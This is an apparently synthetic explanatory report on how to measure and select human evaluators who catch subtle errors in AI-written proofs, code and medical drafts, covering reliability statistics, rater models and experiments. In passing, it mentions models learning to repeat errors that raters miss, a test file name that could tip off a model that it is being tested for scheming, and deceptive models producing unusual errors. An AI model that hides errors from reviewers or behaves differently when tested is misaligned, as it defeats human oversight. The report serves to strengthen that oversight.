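# Measuring and selecting for human skill at catching subtle AI errors

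## What catching a subtle AI error involves

A subtle error is a mistake in otherwise plausible work that a competent reader can miss on a normal reading. AI systems make such errors in proofs, literature summaries, medical reports and computer code, and many organisations pay or require people to catch them. Their titles include rater, annotator, labeler and reviewer, but this report calls them all evaluators. Some evaluators will catch more errors than others in any given week, but it is much less obvious that the difference lasts, that a screening test could find the better evaluators before they start work, or that training could produce more of them.

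In February 2026, for example, a team of mathematicians challenged AI systems with ten research problems, called First Proof, and held back the solutions. OpenAI (2026) posted its model's attempts and thought the proof of problem 2 was likely correct. It concluded that the proof was wrong after the team published its commentary and other readers examined the argument. In the team's own earlier trials, Scientific American reported, AI systems wrote a confident proof for every problem, but only two of the ten were correct.

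Citation errors are harder to notice. An AI system may cite a paper that does not exist, which a search will usually reveal. It may also misreport what a real paper says, and the evaluator has to read the paper to catch that. Telling the system to be careful does not guarantee accuracy. Nature reported that models working on First Proof problems produced false statements even when instructed to check their references.

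Code can pass every visible test and still be wrong. Suppose an AI system writes a function that treats every year divisible by four as a leap year. The function is right about 2000, 2023 and 2024, so it passes every test if the test file contains only those years. But it is wrong about 2100, which is not a leap year.

People look for errors like these both when developing AI systems and when using them. Raters score a model's answers, and developers train the next version on those scores, so the model can learn to repeat mistakes that raters miss. Benchmark builders check questions and answer keys. Programmers review AI-written code before adding it to a product, radiologists sign off on reports that an AI tool helped write, and researchers referee papers that AI agents drafted.

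Better models make fewer mistakes, but the mistakes that remain may be harder to find. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, gives several reasons. Training on human approval removes the mistakes people notice but leaves the rest. AI agents also make mistakes that no human colleague would make, so reviewers do not think to look for them. For example, an agent might build a test for covert scheming and name the file "scheming_test.py", which could reveal to the model that it is being tested. Agents also produce more work than people can read carefully, and some of it may eventually rely on arguments that people cannot follow. The paper is about AI safety research, and it presents an argument rather than measurements of what reviewers miss. Bowkis and colleagues also acknowledge that many current errors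 are fairly easy to catch.

Finding a rare error also requires checking a lot of correct work. *The Shape of Math To Come* (2025) describes a hypothetical AI system that sends a mathematician 100 papers a day, one of them flawed. The mathematician must check all 100, and may still miss the flawed one. Readers learn which human authors' work needs a closer look, but they can't prioritize this way when every paper comes from the same AI system.

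*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that OSVerify, an AI checking tool, found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints on central problems. OpenAI's internal review had missed all of these mistakes, and outside experts confirmed them. The main conclusions survived revision. In *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) studied assessments of ten results that OpenAI announced in August and found no surviving confirmed error of substance in a principal result. An evaluator who asked only whether the conclusion looked right would have missed the mistakes in work like this, because they were in the supporting steps.

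### What EU law asks of overseers

The EU's AI Act makes competent human oversight a legal duty, but the duty is not yet binding. In the text published by the European Commission, *Article 26* requires organisations that use high-risk AI systems to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and to support them. *Article 14* requires systems to be designed so that those people can understand the system's limits, detect anomalies, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. For remote biometric identification, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border work.

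The duty was to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus and in force since 27 July 2026, moved that date to 2 December 2027. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, the duty now starts on 2 August 2028. Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless someone substantially modifies them, as the law firm summary Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains for the Annex III uses. Systems for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply. The Omnibus did not change the wording of Article 26, since the list of amendments in the Future of Life Institute's copy, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), goes from Article 25 to Article 27.

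Neither article specifies how much competence is necessary or how an employer should test for it. Under the Omnibus, employers now need not guarantee any specific level of AI literacy, a related duty, in any individual. Langer, Lazar and Baum, in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe the resulting choice between checklists, which are simple but may not work, and empirical tests, which take a lot of resources and have to cover many different settings. The EU's data protection supervisor, the EDPS (2025), counts oversight as effective only when it has a tangible, positive effect on outcomes. By that standard, a training certificate is little evidence of effective oversight, and an employer would need to know whether the overseer catches errors. The oversight duty covers only high-risk systems, so most code reviewers and raters of training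 data fall outside it.

### Noticing, finding, confirming, acting

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides oversight into monitoring, assessing the risk, deciding and intervening. In its example, a radiologist spots a wrong output from an AI tool, judges that it endangers the patient, decides to override it and changes the report. Catching an error is a narrower job, and it helps to look more closely at what happens before the decision. The evaluator has to notice that something seems wrong, find the mistake, confirm that it is one, and act.

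Evaluators miss errors when the text gives no cue, or when they have stopped looking for one. *What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026) says AI can produce arguments that "appear convincing while containing subtle gaps", so these arguments may lack the clumsiness that often reveals weak human work. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, also leads evaluators to miss errors. Article 14 names this bias and calls for overseers to stay aware of it. Time pressure and productivity targets that reward quick acceptance make it worse. Attention also tends to slip when errors are rare.

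An evaluator may sense that a proof is wrong and still blame a sound step. A yes/no test would miss this kind of mistake, giving full credit to a reviewer who calls a paper flawed because they dislike its notation when the real problem is a broken lemma. Finding the actual error usually takes domain expertise, or knowledge of the output's subject. *What Does It Take to Research with AI?* (Ribeiro, Santos and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 40 studies of researchers' use of AI and found that domain expertise, together with oversight of the output, was the competency that came up most often. Without it, researchers may accept plausible but flawed answers. The review counted the competencies that articles describe and did not compare how often experts and novices catch errors, so it makes a link between expertise and catching errors likely but does not measure its size.

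Confirming a reported error before accepting it protects correct work from the evaluator's mistakes. In one of the August proofs that Sienicki and Sienicki examined, a reviewer reported a polarity error and later withdrew it, because the software that extracted text from the PDF had dropped an overbar from the reviewer's copy. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) made confirmation a separate stage. An AI judge compared AI proofs with human ones and flagged errors, and two mathematically trained experts then ruled on each. They overturned the verdict on three proofs that the judge had faulted for omitting the case of cubes, because the propositions concerned only squares and the human proof had covered more than it needed to.

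Acting on an error depends on more than the evaluator. Gaube and colleagues list authority, willingness and a workable intervention among the conditions, and a junior reviewer who has confirmed an error may lack all three. Occasional failures at each step also add up, so someone who independently succeeds nine times in ten at each of four steps gets only about 66% of errors corrected.

The skill is the ability to notice, find and confirm mistakes in plausible AI output while leaving sound work alone. Whether anyone then corrects the mistakes depends partly on the workplace.

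### Abilities that resemble it

Telling whether a person or an AI produced something is a different task from catching errors in it. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) tested whether people could tell AI teammates from human ones. It scored a hit when a participant correctly identified an AI, whether or not the AI had said anything false. An evaluator usually knows that the work came from an AI system, so even perfect skill at recognizing AI authorship would not help them pick out the items that contain errors.

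Agreement with other raters is an unreliable measure of skill at catching errors, though it needs no answer key. Bowkis and colleagues point out that human reviewers share systematic biases, and people with the same blind spot agree with each other. If five raters miss a bug and a sixth finds it, the sixth has the lowest agreement score in the group.

General distrust of AI can also look like skill. A person who rejects everything an AI system writes will catch every error but also reject all the good work. A tester can distinguish this person from a skilled evaluator only by checking how they judge work without errors.

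### Measuring skill apart from readiness to flag

An evaluator's catch rate is the share of real errors they flag, and their false alarm rate is the share of sound items they flag. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise, combines the two rates. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to detecting inaccurate and unfair AI outputs.

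The theory supposes that every item leaves the evaluator with some impression of wrongness. Flawed items leave a stronger impression on average, but the two groups overlap, since some sound work looks odd and some flawed work looks fine. The evaluator flags whatever passes a personal threshold. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations, on the assumption that both groups follow bell curves of equal width. Readiness to flag is a matter of where the threshold sits, and the usual measure of the threshold is the criterion, c. In the form that Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, use:

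d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(catch rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

The function z turns a proportion into the point on a standard bell curve that has that proportion of the area below it. A low or negative c means the evaluator flags readily.

Suppose reviewer A flags 80% of flawed items and 40% of sound ones, while reviewer B flags 60% and 5%. For A, z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.40) is −0.25, so d′ is about 1.1. For B, the values are 0.25 and −1.64, so d′ is about 1.9. Each reviewer then checks 2,000 items, of which 5% are flawed.

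| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 80% | 60% |
| False alarm rate | 40% | 5% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.1 | 1.9 |
| Criterion (c) | −0.3 | 0.7 |
| Flawed items flagged, out of 100 | 80 | 60 |
| Sound items flagged, out of 1,900 | 760 | 95 |
| Share of flags that are right | 10% | 39% |

An employer who looked only at catch rates would hire A, even though nine in ten of A's 840 flags are wrong and someone has to check them all. Overall accuracy is also misleading, because a person who never flags anything gets 95% of the items right, compared with 93% for B and 61% for A.

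Even for an employer who fears missed errors above all, it would make more sense to choose B and ask B to flag more freely than to choose A, although A misses 20 errors where B misses 40. If B lowered the threshold until the false alarm rate reached A's 40%, B's catch rate would be about 95% under the model. If A became as cautious as B, A's catch rate would fall to about 29%. These figures assume bell curves and that people can move their thresholds on request, but they show why it is better to select for sensitivity. In short tests, a reviewer may catch every error, which is a problem because z(1) is infinite. The study of AI teammates used a standard remedy, adding half a hit to the count and one item to the total. How likely it is that a lead like B's reflects skill rather than luck depends on the number of items.

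Benk and Miller found that sensitivity and threshold can change separately. They asked 290 people in the UK to judge whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme. Some worked alone, and others had help from an AI system that was right 70% of the time. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but participants who received a recommendation from the system set their threshold for accepting a theme 0.19 to 0.34 lower than those who worked alone. Participants who could explore the evidence without a recommendation did not set a significantly different threshold from the unaided group. Task knowledge predicted higher sensitivity and had no effect on the threshold.

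Lay people looking for themes in word puzzles are doing a very different task from engineers reviewing code, so we can infer little about error-catching from the size of the shift. The separation is still a warning for anyone who designs a screening test, because two evaluators with equal knowledge could have different catch rates if one of them saw the AI system's recommendation first.

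## How to tell a real difference in skill from luck

Suppose 100 evaluators each check ten AI-written reports, and each report contains one planted error, inserted by the experimenter so that catches can be scored. Suppose also that all 100 people are equally skilled, with an even chance of catching any one error. Their scores will still differ by luck. Five or six of them will probably catch eight or more errors, and about as many will catch two or fewer. A manager might see the first group as stars and the second as failures, but a second test would probably put mostly different people in each group.

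If people's true catch rates instead differ, with an average of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.15, their scores on the ten errors have a standard deviation of 2.1 errors, compared with 1.6 in the equally skilled group. The two sets of results would be hard to tell apart by eye, so a spread of scores on one short test is little evidence that people differ in skill.

Reviewers A and B from the previous section differed in sensitivity by 0.8. If each had checked only 20 flawed and 20 sound items, the standard error of that difference would be about 0.7, so the difference could easily be luck. With 100 items of each kind, the standard error would fall to about 0.3.

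### Reliability and its forms

Reliability is the share of the differences in test scores that reflects lasting differences between people and not chance. Classical test theory treats each score as the sum of a true score, which is the average a person would get over endless repeats, and an error. This gives:

reliability = variance of true scores ÷ (variance of true scores + variance of errors)

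*Understanding Measurement Precision from a Regression Perspective* (2024) describes reliability as the proportion of the variance in observed scores that differences in true scores explain. Variance is the square of the standard deviation. If everyone is equally skilled, reliability is 0 no matter how widely the scores spread.

Testers can't observe true scores, so they check whether people keep the same rank order when they repeat the measurement. The split-half method needs only one sitting, because the tester correlates people's scores on the odd-numbered items with their scores on the even-numbered items. With parallel forms, people take two tests with different items of the same kind and difficulty. Test-retest reliability is the correlation between scores on two occasions, perhaps weeks apart.

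These methods can give different results. An evaluator who slept badly will do poorly on both halves of that day's test, so a split-half figure can make a bad night look like a lack of skill. An employer who wants to measure lasting differences needs to leave a gap between sittings. Using new items the second time also makes sense, because people remember errors they have already found.

Half a test is less reliable than the whole, so a split-half correlation needs a correction. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of a test that is n times as long as one with reliability r:

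new reliability = n × r ÷ [1 + (n − 1) × r]

In the group with real differences, the two halves of the ten-error test would correlate at about 0.33. Setting n to 2 gives a reliability of 0.50 for the full test. Starting from that 0.50, setting n to 4 gives 0.80 for a test of 40 errors. The formula assumes that the extra items resemble the old ones, so it does not apply if a tester runs out of subtle errors and adds obvious ones.

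Kuder and Richardson published a shortcut in 1937, known as KR-21, that needs only the number of items, the mean and the spread:

KR-21 = k ÷ (k − 1) × [1 − k × m × (1 − m) ÷ s²]

Here k is the number of planted errors, m is the average proportion caught, and s² is the variance of the number caught. For the group with real differences in skill, k is 10, m is 0.50 and s² is 4.53, so KR-21 is 10/9 × (1 − 2.5/4.53), or 0.50. For the equally skilled group, s² is 2.5, so KR-21 is 0. KR-21 treats all the errors as equally hard to catch. A related formula, KR-20, uses the catch rate for each error, and *A new approach to reliability assessment based on Exploratory factor analysis* (2025) shows that KR-21 is never higher than KR-20.

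*Evaluating the Force Concept Inventory for different student groups* (2015) uses, for a physics test, the convention that reliability should be above 0.7 for measuring groups and above 0.8 for assessing individuals. The ten-error test falls below both thresholds, and the 40-error test is right at 0.8.

Reliability also depends on who takes the test. Krajcsi (2026), in *Reliability and statistical power*, explains that the same amount of noise matters more in a uniform group, such as university students compared with the general population. This is a problem for employers who test only people they have already filtered. If the standard deviation of true catch rates were 0.075 instead of 0.15, the reliability of the 40-error test would drop from 0.80 to 0.48 with no change to the test.

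Some people may be consistently more willing than others to flag output as wrong, so catch rates can differ reliably even if everyone is equally good at telling errors from correct output. A high reliability figure for catch rates is therefore not proof of a difference in skill. Reliability should be calculated from a score that also counts false alarms.

Estimating reliability takes more people than researchers usually recruit. In *Sample size matters when estimating test–retest reliability of behaviour*, Williams, FitzGibbon and colleagues (2025) gave 150 people a learning game twice, about 12 days apart, and then simulated samples of different sizes. For a typical behavioural measure, they needed 167 people to estimate the differences between individuals to within 0.05 with 80% confidence, while reliability studies often use about 30. The game required players to notice when the better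 of two choices had switched, so the exact number may not apply to error-catching. Still, a pilot with 30 evaluators is unlikely to settle whether a screening test works.

### What a more reliable test gains an employer

Suppose an employer tests a large pool of applicants and hires the top tenth. True catch rates again average 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.15, so their variance is 0.15², or 0.0225.

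If an evaluator's true catch rate is p, luck gives their score on k errors a variance of p(1 − p)/k. Across the pool, p(1 − p) averages 0.50 × 0.50 − 0.0225, or 0.2275, so the variance due to luck averages about 0.0228 on the ten-error test and 0.0057 on the 40-error test. The reliability of the ten-error test is therefore 0.0225 ÷ (0.0225 + 0.0228), or about 0.50. The same calculation gives about 0.80 for the 40-error test.

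If scores follow a bell curve, the top tenth average 1.755 standard deviations above the mean. Scores on the short test have a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.213, so the people hired average 0.50 + 1.755 × 0.213, or 0.87. Some of their 0.37 lead over the mean is luck. Multiplying the lead by the test's reliability, which is also 0.50, gives the part due to skill, so their true average is 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.37, or about 0.69.

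| | 10 planted errors | 40 planted errors |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of true catch rates | 0.0225 | 0.0225 |
| Variance from luck | 0.0228 | 0.0057 |
| Reliability | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Average test score of the top tenth | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| True average catch rate of the top tenth | 0.69 | 0.74 |

Hiring at random would give a catch rate of 0.50, and a perfect test would give 0.76. The short test therefore provides about 70% of the possible gain, and adding 30 more errors to it raises the catch rate by only five percentage points, because the gain grows with the square root of reliability. For an employer who hires many people and can tolerate some bad choices, a short test is much better than none.

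The short test is much less useful for judging one person. Someone who catches nine errors out of ten has an expected true catch rate of only about 0.70. A pass mark of eight would also reject about six in ten applicants whose true rate is 0.70.

The figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that all the errors are equally hard, that catching one does not affect the chance of catching the next, that everyone has the same false alarm rate, and that people work as well on the job as on the test. The bell curve is also an approximation, since nobody can catch fewer than none or more than all of the errors. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) fits scores with a beta-binomial model, which stays within those limits. Using such a model here lowers both hiring results by less than 0.01, and the approximation matters far less than the assumption about work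 on the job.

### Strong effects that rank people poorly

A task can produce a strong average effect and still be poor at ranking people, which Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017) called the reliability paradox. An experiment in which confident AI advice reliably makes people miss errors may therefore make a poor screening test.

Researchers gave seven well-known laboratory tasks to three groups of undergraduates, 154 people in all, and repeated the tasks about three weeks later. In the Stroop task, people name the colour of the ink in which a word appears, and they are slower when the word names a different colour. In one large replication project, every laboratory that tried to reproduce this effect succeeded. Yet the test-retest reliability of the slowdown was only 0.60 in one group and 0.66 in another, although everyone completed 720 trials per session. For the flanker task, in which people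 report the direction of an arrow surrounded by distracting symbols, the figures were 0.40 and 0.57. Some other effects had reliabilities near zero. Impulsiveness questionnaires, designed to tell people apart, had reliabilities between 0.70 and 0.91 with the same students.

An experimenter wants people to react alike, because differences between them make an average effect harder to detect, but a test of individual skill needs those differences. Suppose confident AI advice lowers catch rates by 0.20 on average, with a standard deviation of only 0.05 between people, and each person checks 40 flawed items with the advice and 40 without. Twenty people would be enough to show the average effect convincingly. But the reliability of each person's measured drop would be about 0.17, making it almost useless for identifying people who resist bad advice.

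Subtracting one score from another makes the result less reliable. In Hedge and colleagues' first flanker group, reaction times in the two conditions compared had reliabilities of 0.74 and 0.66, but the difference between the two times had a reliability of 0.40. Subtracting removes what the two measurements share, including much of the real variation between people, and keeps the noise of both. Sensitivity is also a difference between two scores, so it may take more items to measure reliably than a catch rate does.

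Better task design can make measurements of individuals more reliable. *Calibration of cognitive tests to address the reliability paradox for decision-conflict tasks* reports five experiments with adjusted versions of these tasks that pushed people to process the conflicting information. A flanker task and a combined task each measured individuals reliably in under 100 trials. In a study of more than 250 people, *A measure of reliability convergence to select and optimize cognitive tasks* found that reliability rose with the number of trials, at different rates for different tasks, and that stable measurement may take more than one session. All these tasks measure quick reactions and simple choices, so their reliabilities are weak evidence of how reliably a test could measure skill at reviewing proofs. The statistical argument still applies to such a test, and anyone who adapts an experiment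 into a screening test should measure its reliability again.

### When experts disagree about the errors

So far the tester has known where every error was. With real AI output, someone has to decide where the errors are, and experts often disagree. For *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) asked specialists to check AI-written arguments, exam answers and computer programs. The table gives the specialists' raw agreement and kappa, which is 0 when agreement is what chance would produce and 1 when it is perfect.

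| Material | What the experts judged | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python programs | Whether the program solves the problem | 96.6% | 0.93 |
| Lojban, a constructed language | Whether each sentence of an argument has a flaw | 84.1% | 0.66 |
| Law | Whether each sentence of an argument has a flaw | 80.3% | 0.52 |
| Surgery | Whether each sentence of an argument has a flaw | 79.9% | 0.58 |
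| Hard medical exam questions | Which answer is best | 60.8% | 0.51 |

Programmers can run the code, which helps explain why they agreed most. The medical questions were hard partly by design, since the researchers chose mostly questions on which an AI model's answer differed from the official key. That choice would also tend to select questions where the key is wrong. The clinicians typically spent about half an hour on each question and could search online, yet neither clinician chose the official answer on 97 of the 319 questions.

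Experts agreed less about what the error was than about whether there was one. Programmers also read arguments about whether a program worked. They agreed on whether the verdict was right for 92% of the arguments, but their descriptions of the flaw matched only 60% of the time. When the verdict was right but the reasoning was faulty, the descriptions matched only 26% of the time. An AI model judged the matches, so some of the mismatches may be its mistakes. Even so, this is worrying for anyone who wants to test for subtle errors, because agreement was lowest when flawed reasoning led to a correct conclusion. OSVerify found the same kind of error in OpenAI's mathematics preprints.

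Mistakes in the answer key distort the ranking as well as lowering everyone's score. If the key is wrong on a fifth of the items, a perfect evaluator scores 80%, and someone who shares the key writer's misconceptions can score higher. The usual remedy is to drop disputed items, which does raise agreement. On part of the surgery material, the original reviewers agreed on 82% of sentences. When Recchia and colleagues showed only those sentences to three new clinicians, the majority verdict matched the original one on 91%. But the filter removed a fifth of all the surgery sentences, and those may include the subtlest errors. A test built from the remaining sentences has a more trustworthy key but may no longer measure the skill the employer needs.

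### Scoring evaluators without an answer key

If several raters judge the same items, statistical models can estimate how accurate each rater is without an answer key. The best known is the Dawid-Skene model, proposed in 1979 to recover patients' true answers from imperfect records. It gives each rater a separate error rate for each type of item, so a rater can have both a catch rate and a false alarm rate. The model's key assumption is that raters err independently for a given true answer (*Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences*, 2019).

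*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes the calculation, which alternates between two steps. It starts with rough guesses about which items are flawed, perhaps from a majority vote. One step uses the current error rates to estimate the chance that each item is flawed. The other uses those chances to update each rater's error rates and the overall share of flawed items. The steps repeat until the estimates barely change.

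Suppose half the items are flawed, and five raters each have a catch rate of 0.7 and a false alarm rate of 0.1 under the current estimates. One rater flags an item and the other four pass it. If the item is flawed, the chance of that pattern is 0.7 × 0.3⁴, or about 0.006. If it is sound, the chance is 0.1 × 0.9⁴, or about 0.066. Under the model, the chance that the item is flawed is therefore about 8%.

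This works well when the assumptions hold. In simulations with independent errors, *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) found that weighting raters by their estimated accuracy beat majority vote whenever the raters varied in quality. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated annotators sorting products and found that Dawid-Skene recovered the right label 8.7 to 10.8 percentage points more often than majority vote when annotators had different error rates for the two categories. That resembles error-catching, where people may rarely flag sound work but often miss flawed work. The simulation included two deliberately bad annotators. In a separate simulation that replaced them with mediocre ones, the advantage was only 3.0 to 3.5 points.

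Suppose the item in the five-rater example really was flawed, and the other four raters missed the error for the same reason. The model treats their four passes as independent evidence that the item is sound, so it counts the correct flag mostly as a false alarm and lowers the estimated accuracy of the only rater who was right. A strong record reduces this problem. If the rater who flagged the item already had an estimated catch rate of 0.95 and a false alarm rate of 0.01, the estimated chance that the item is flawed would rise to 54%. But without an answer key, a rater can build such a record only on errors that others also catch, so the model, like a simple agreement score, tends to underrate people who find errors that everyone else misses.

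AI judges often make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine AI models judge how pairs of sentences relate, using the majority of 100 human labels as the correct answer. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item. Dawid-Skene and accuracy-weighted voting closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved. Human annotators' errors were less correlated on the same measure, so the problem may be milder with people, but they judged short sentences rather than looking for subtle flaws in long arguments.

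The estimates can also be wrong despite having narrow margins of error. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) tested repeated AI judgments in 42 settings and compared the estimates with human labels that the models had not used. The version that assumed independence underestimated the total error rate in all 42, typically by 0.31. On one of the two datasets, its margins of error were about a twelfth as wide as those of a version that allowed for correlation. That second version did better but still underestimated the error rate in 26 settings.

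Medical researchers have the same problem when they compare diagnostic tests without a perfect one to check against. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* explains that errors become dependent when tests work in a similar way or when some cases are hard for all of them. Evaluators who have the same training or face the same polished argument can also make dependent errors. In simulations, *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* found that wrongly assuming independence biased the accuracy estimates but was still much better than treating one imperfect test as the truth. By analogy, a Dawid-Skene estimate may be better than scoring everyone against a single fallible expert.

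An obvious fix is to give less weight to agreement among raters whose errors usually coincide. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) describes such a filter for AI judges and a case in which it fails. If the wrong majority happens to consist of judges whose errors are usually uncorrelated or opposed, their agreement appears to come from a diverse group, and the filter gives it a high score.

### Item response and Rasch models

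Errors also differ in difficulty, and item response theory takes this into account. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, the chance that an evaluator catches an error depends on the gap between the evaluator's ability and the error's difficulty:

chance of catching = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(difficulty − ability))

An evaluator with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance of catching an error of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance of catching one of difficulty 2. Two evaluators who checked different items can then be compared on the same scale, as long as enough items overlap to link them. If the tester planted the errors and so knows the answers, this works even for errors that most people miss, which get a high difficulty.

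Without a key, the same idea runs into the old problem. GLAD, a model that *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* describes as an extension of Dawid-Skene, multiplies a rater's ability by the item's easiness:

chance of a correct label = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−ability × easiness))

If a rater's ability and an item's easiness are both positive, the chance of a correct rating is always above one half, so the model cannot represent an error that most competent raters miss. Negative easiness would allow such an error, but then the most able raters would be the most likely to miss it.

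Many-facet Rasch models handle graded scores, such as marks from 1 to 7, and add a term for how harsh each rater is. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, use this version:

log-odds of the higher of two adjacent marks = quality of the output − difficulty of the criterion − severity of the rater − threshold for that mark

One analysis adjusted the marks that 15 trained raters gave to news summaries, most of them written by AI models. Some raters were consistently lenient, others were consistently severe, and one kept unusually close to the middle of the scale. After the adjustment, two models trained on human feedback ranked highest, above a model that had beaten them on raw averages.

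The adjustment makes comparisons between AI systems fairer when raters differ only in harshness. But severity is measured against the other raters, so a rater who marks summaries down for factual errors that the others missed will look severe, and the model will correct for it. A developer who used severity estimates to find problem raters could dismiss the best rater. Checking some of the disputed summaries against the original articles would show whether a harsh rater was right.

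### Whether the test predicts the work

Predictive validity is how well a test score predicts performance on the job. An employer can estimate it by testing new evaluators and, some months later, correlating their scores with the share of real errors each person caught.

Noise in either measure lowers this correlation. Hedge and colleagues use a formula of Spearman's in which the observed correlation equals the true one multiplied by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. Suppose the 40-error test has a reliability of 0.80, and the work record covers only ten known errors and has a reliability of 0.50. Even if the test measured exactly the right skill, the observed correlation would be only about 0.63. A true correlation of 0.6 would appear as 0.38, so an employer might discard a useful test. Studying only the people who passed lowers the observed correlation further, because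 they differ less from one another than the applicants did.

A long test of the wrong skill can also be worse than a short test of the right one. For the employer who hires the top tenth, true skill on the 40-error test might correlate at 0.6 with true skill at the work. If so, and if catch rates at work have the same average and spread as before, the people hired will catch about 64% of errors. People hired using a ten-error test of the right skill would catch 69%.

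Planted errors may differ from natural ones in ways that weaken the correlation. For the science questions in *FindTheFlaws*, an AI model drafted wrong solutions, and experts then revised most of them to make the errors subtler. For the programs, a model inserted bugs, and the researchers kept those that the same model later failed to spot. Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the flaws somewhat artificial, and that a deceptive model might produce a different mix of errors. A planted error may also clash with the correct work around it, whereas a model that has misunderstood a problem can be wrong consistently from start to finish. An evaluator who is good at spotting such clashes would then do better on the test than on the job.

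Nobody knows how many natural errors a body of work contains, so nobody can calculate a true catch rate for them. A tester can collect errors that came to light later, such as bugs that caused failures or mistakes that led to corrections, and show the original work to new evaluators. These items are realistic and have a reliable answer key, but they leave out the errors that nobody has found. A sensible test would include both planted and natural errors and check whether people who do well on the planted ones also do well on the natural ones.

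People may also try harder when they know they are being tested, or when they expect to find errors. Partway through the medical work in *FindTheFlaws*, the researchers told the clinicians that the AI model did badly on these questions. One clinician's agreement with the official key then rose from 45.6% to 57.6%, and their agreement with the model fell. The other clinicians as a group hardly changed. The questions before and after the announcement were different, so this is weak evidence that the warning caused the improvement. But if some people respond to a warning and others do not, an announced test could change the ranking as well as raise the average. Employers can get closer to measuring ordinary effort by mixing gold items, which are tasks with known answers, unannounced into the normal work, provided that evaluators cannot tell them apart from the rest.

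## Experiments with faulty AI answers and arguments

When experimenters choose which of an AI system's answers will be wrong, they know exactly which errors people miss. Researchers have run such experiments with physicians, students, freelancers and online volunteers. In most of them, people accepted wrong answers more often than they rejected them. It is much less clear whether some people are consistently better at rejecting wrong answers, because the typical participant saw only a few errors in a single session.

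### One perfect score among 20 physicians

In the experiment that most resembles paid review, physicians checked AI-drafted replies to patients. More than 100 health systems use AI to draft replies to messages that patients send through online portals, and the clinician has to correct any mistakes before sending the reply. In a 2025 study in npj Digital Medicine, Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care physicians from the Baltimore-Washington area 18 such drafts in a simulation. Four of the drafts contained errors. One misspelled the name of a drug, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. A third overlooked signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth attributed a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, to a stomach bug.

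According to the summary in PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the 20 physicians missed about two thirds of the errors on average, and at least 13 of them missed each error. Between 35% and 45% sent each flawed draft unedited. So for each error, at least a fifth of the physicians edited the draft but left the mistake in. Afterwards, 90% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were trustworthy.

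One physician dealt with all four errors, but this could be due to chance rather than a rare skill. If all 20 physicians were equally good and caught each error with a probability of one third, the chance that a given physician would catch all four would be (1/3)⁴, or 1 in 81. The chance that at least one of the 20 would do so would be 1 − (80/81)²⁰, or about 22%.

If the physicians' true catch rates instead varied around one third with a standard deviation of 0.15, the chance of at least one perfect score would be about 46%. That is only about twice the chance if all the physicians had the same true catch rate, so the perfect score is weak evidence that they differ. Under this assumption, a test with four errors has a reliability of about 0.31, and the physician who caught all four has an expected true catch rate of only 0.54, so an employer who hired them for their score should expect them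 to miss nearly half the errors in the next batch.

The scoring also makes the result hard to interpret. Biro and colleagues counted a success when the physician's edits removed the error. A physician who rewrites every draft out of habit could remove an error without noticing it, and one who noticed the misspelled drug name might not have bothered to fix it. PcMED Project's listed outcomes also don't include a false alarm rate for the 14 sound drafts, so they don't measure how well physicians could tell faulty drafts from sound ones.

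### Wrong answers to reasoning puzzles

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,372 people. The experiments used seven puzzles from a version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which each question has a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

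Some participants worked alone. Others could consult an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4o as often as they liked and were free to ignore its answers. Hidden instructions made the assistant give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation. In the first experiment, participants with access to the assistant consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles.

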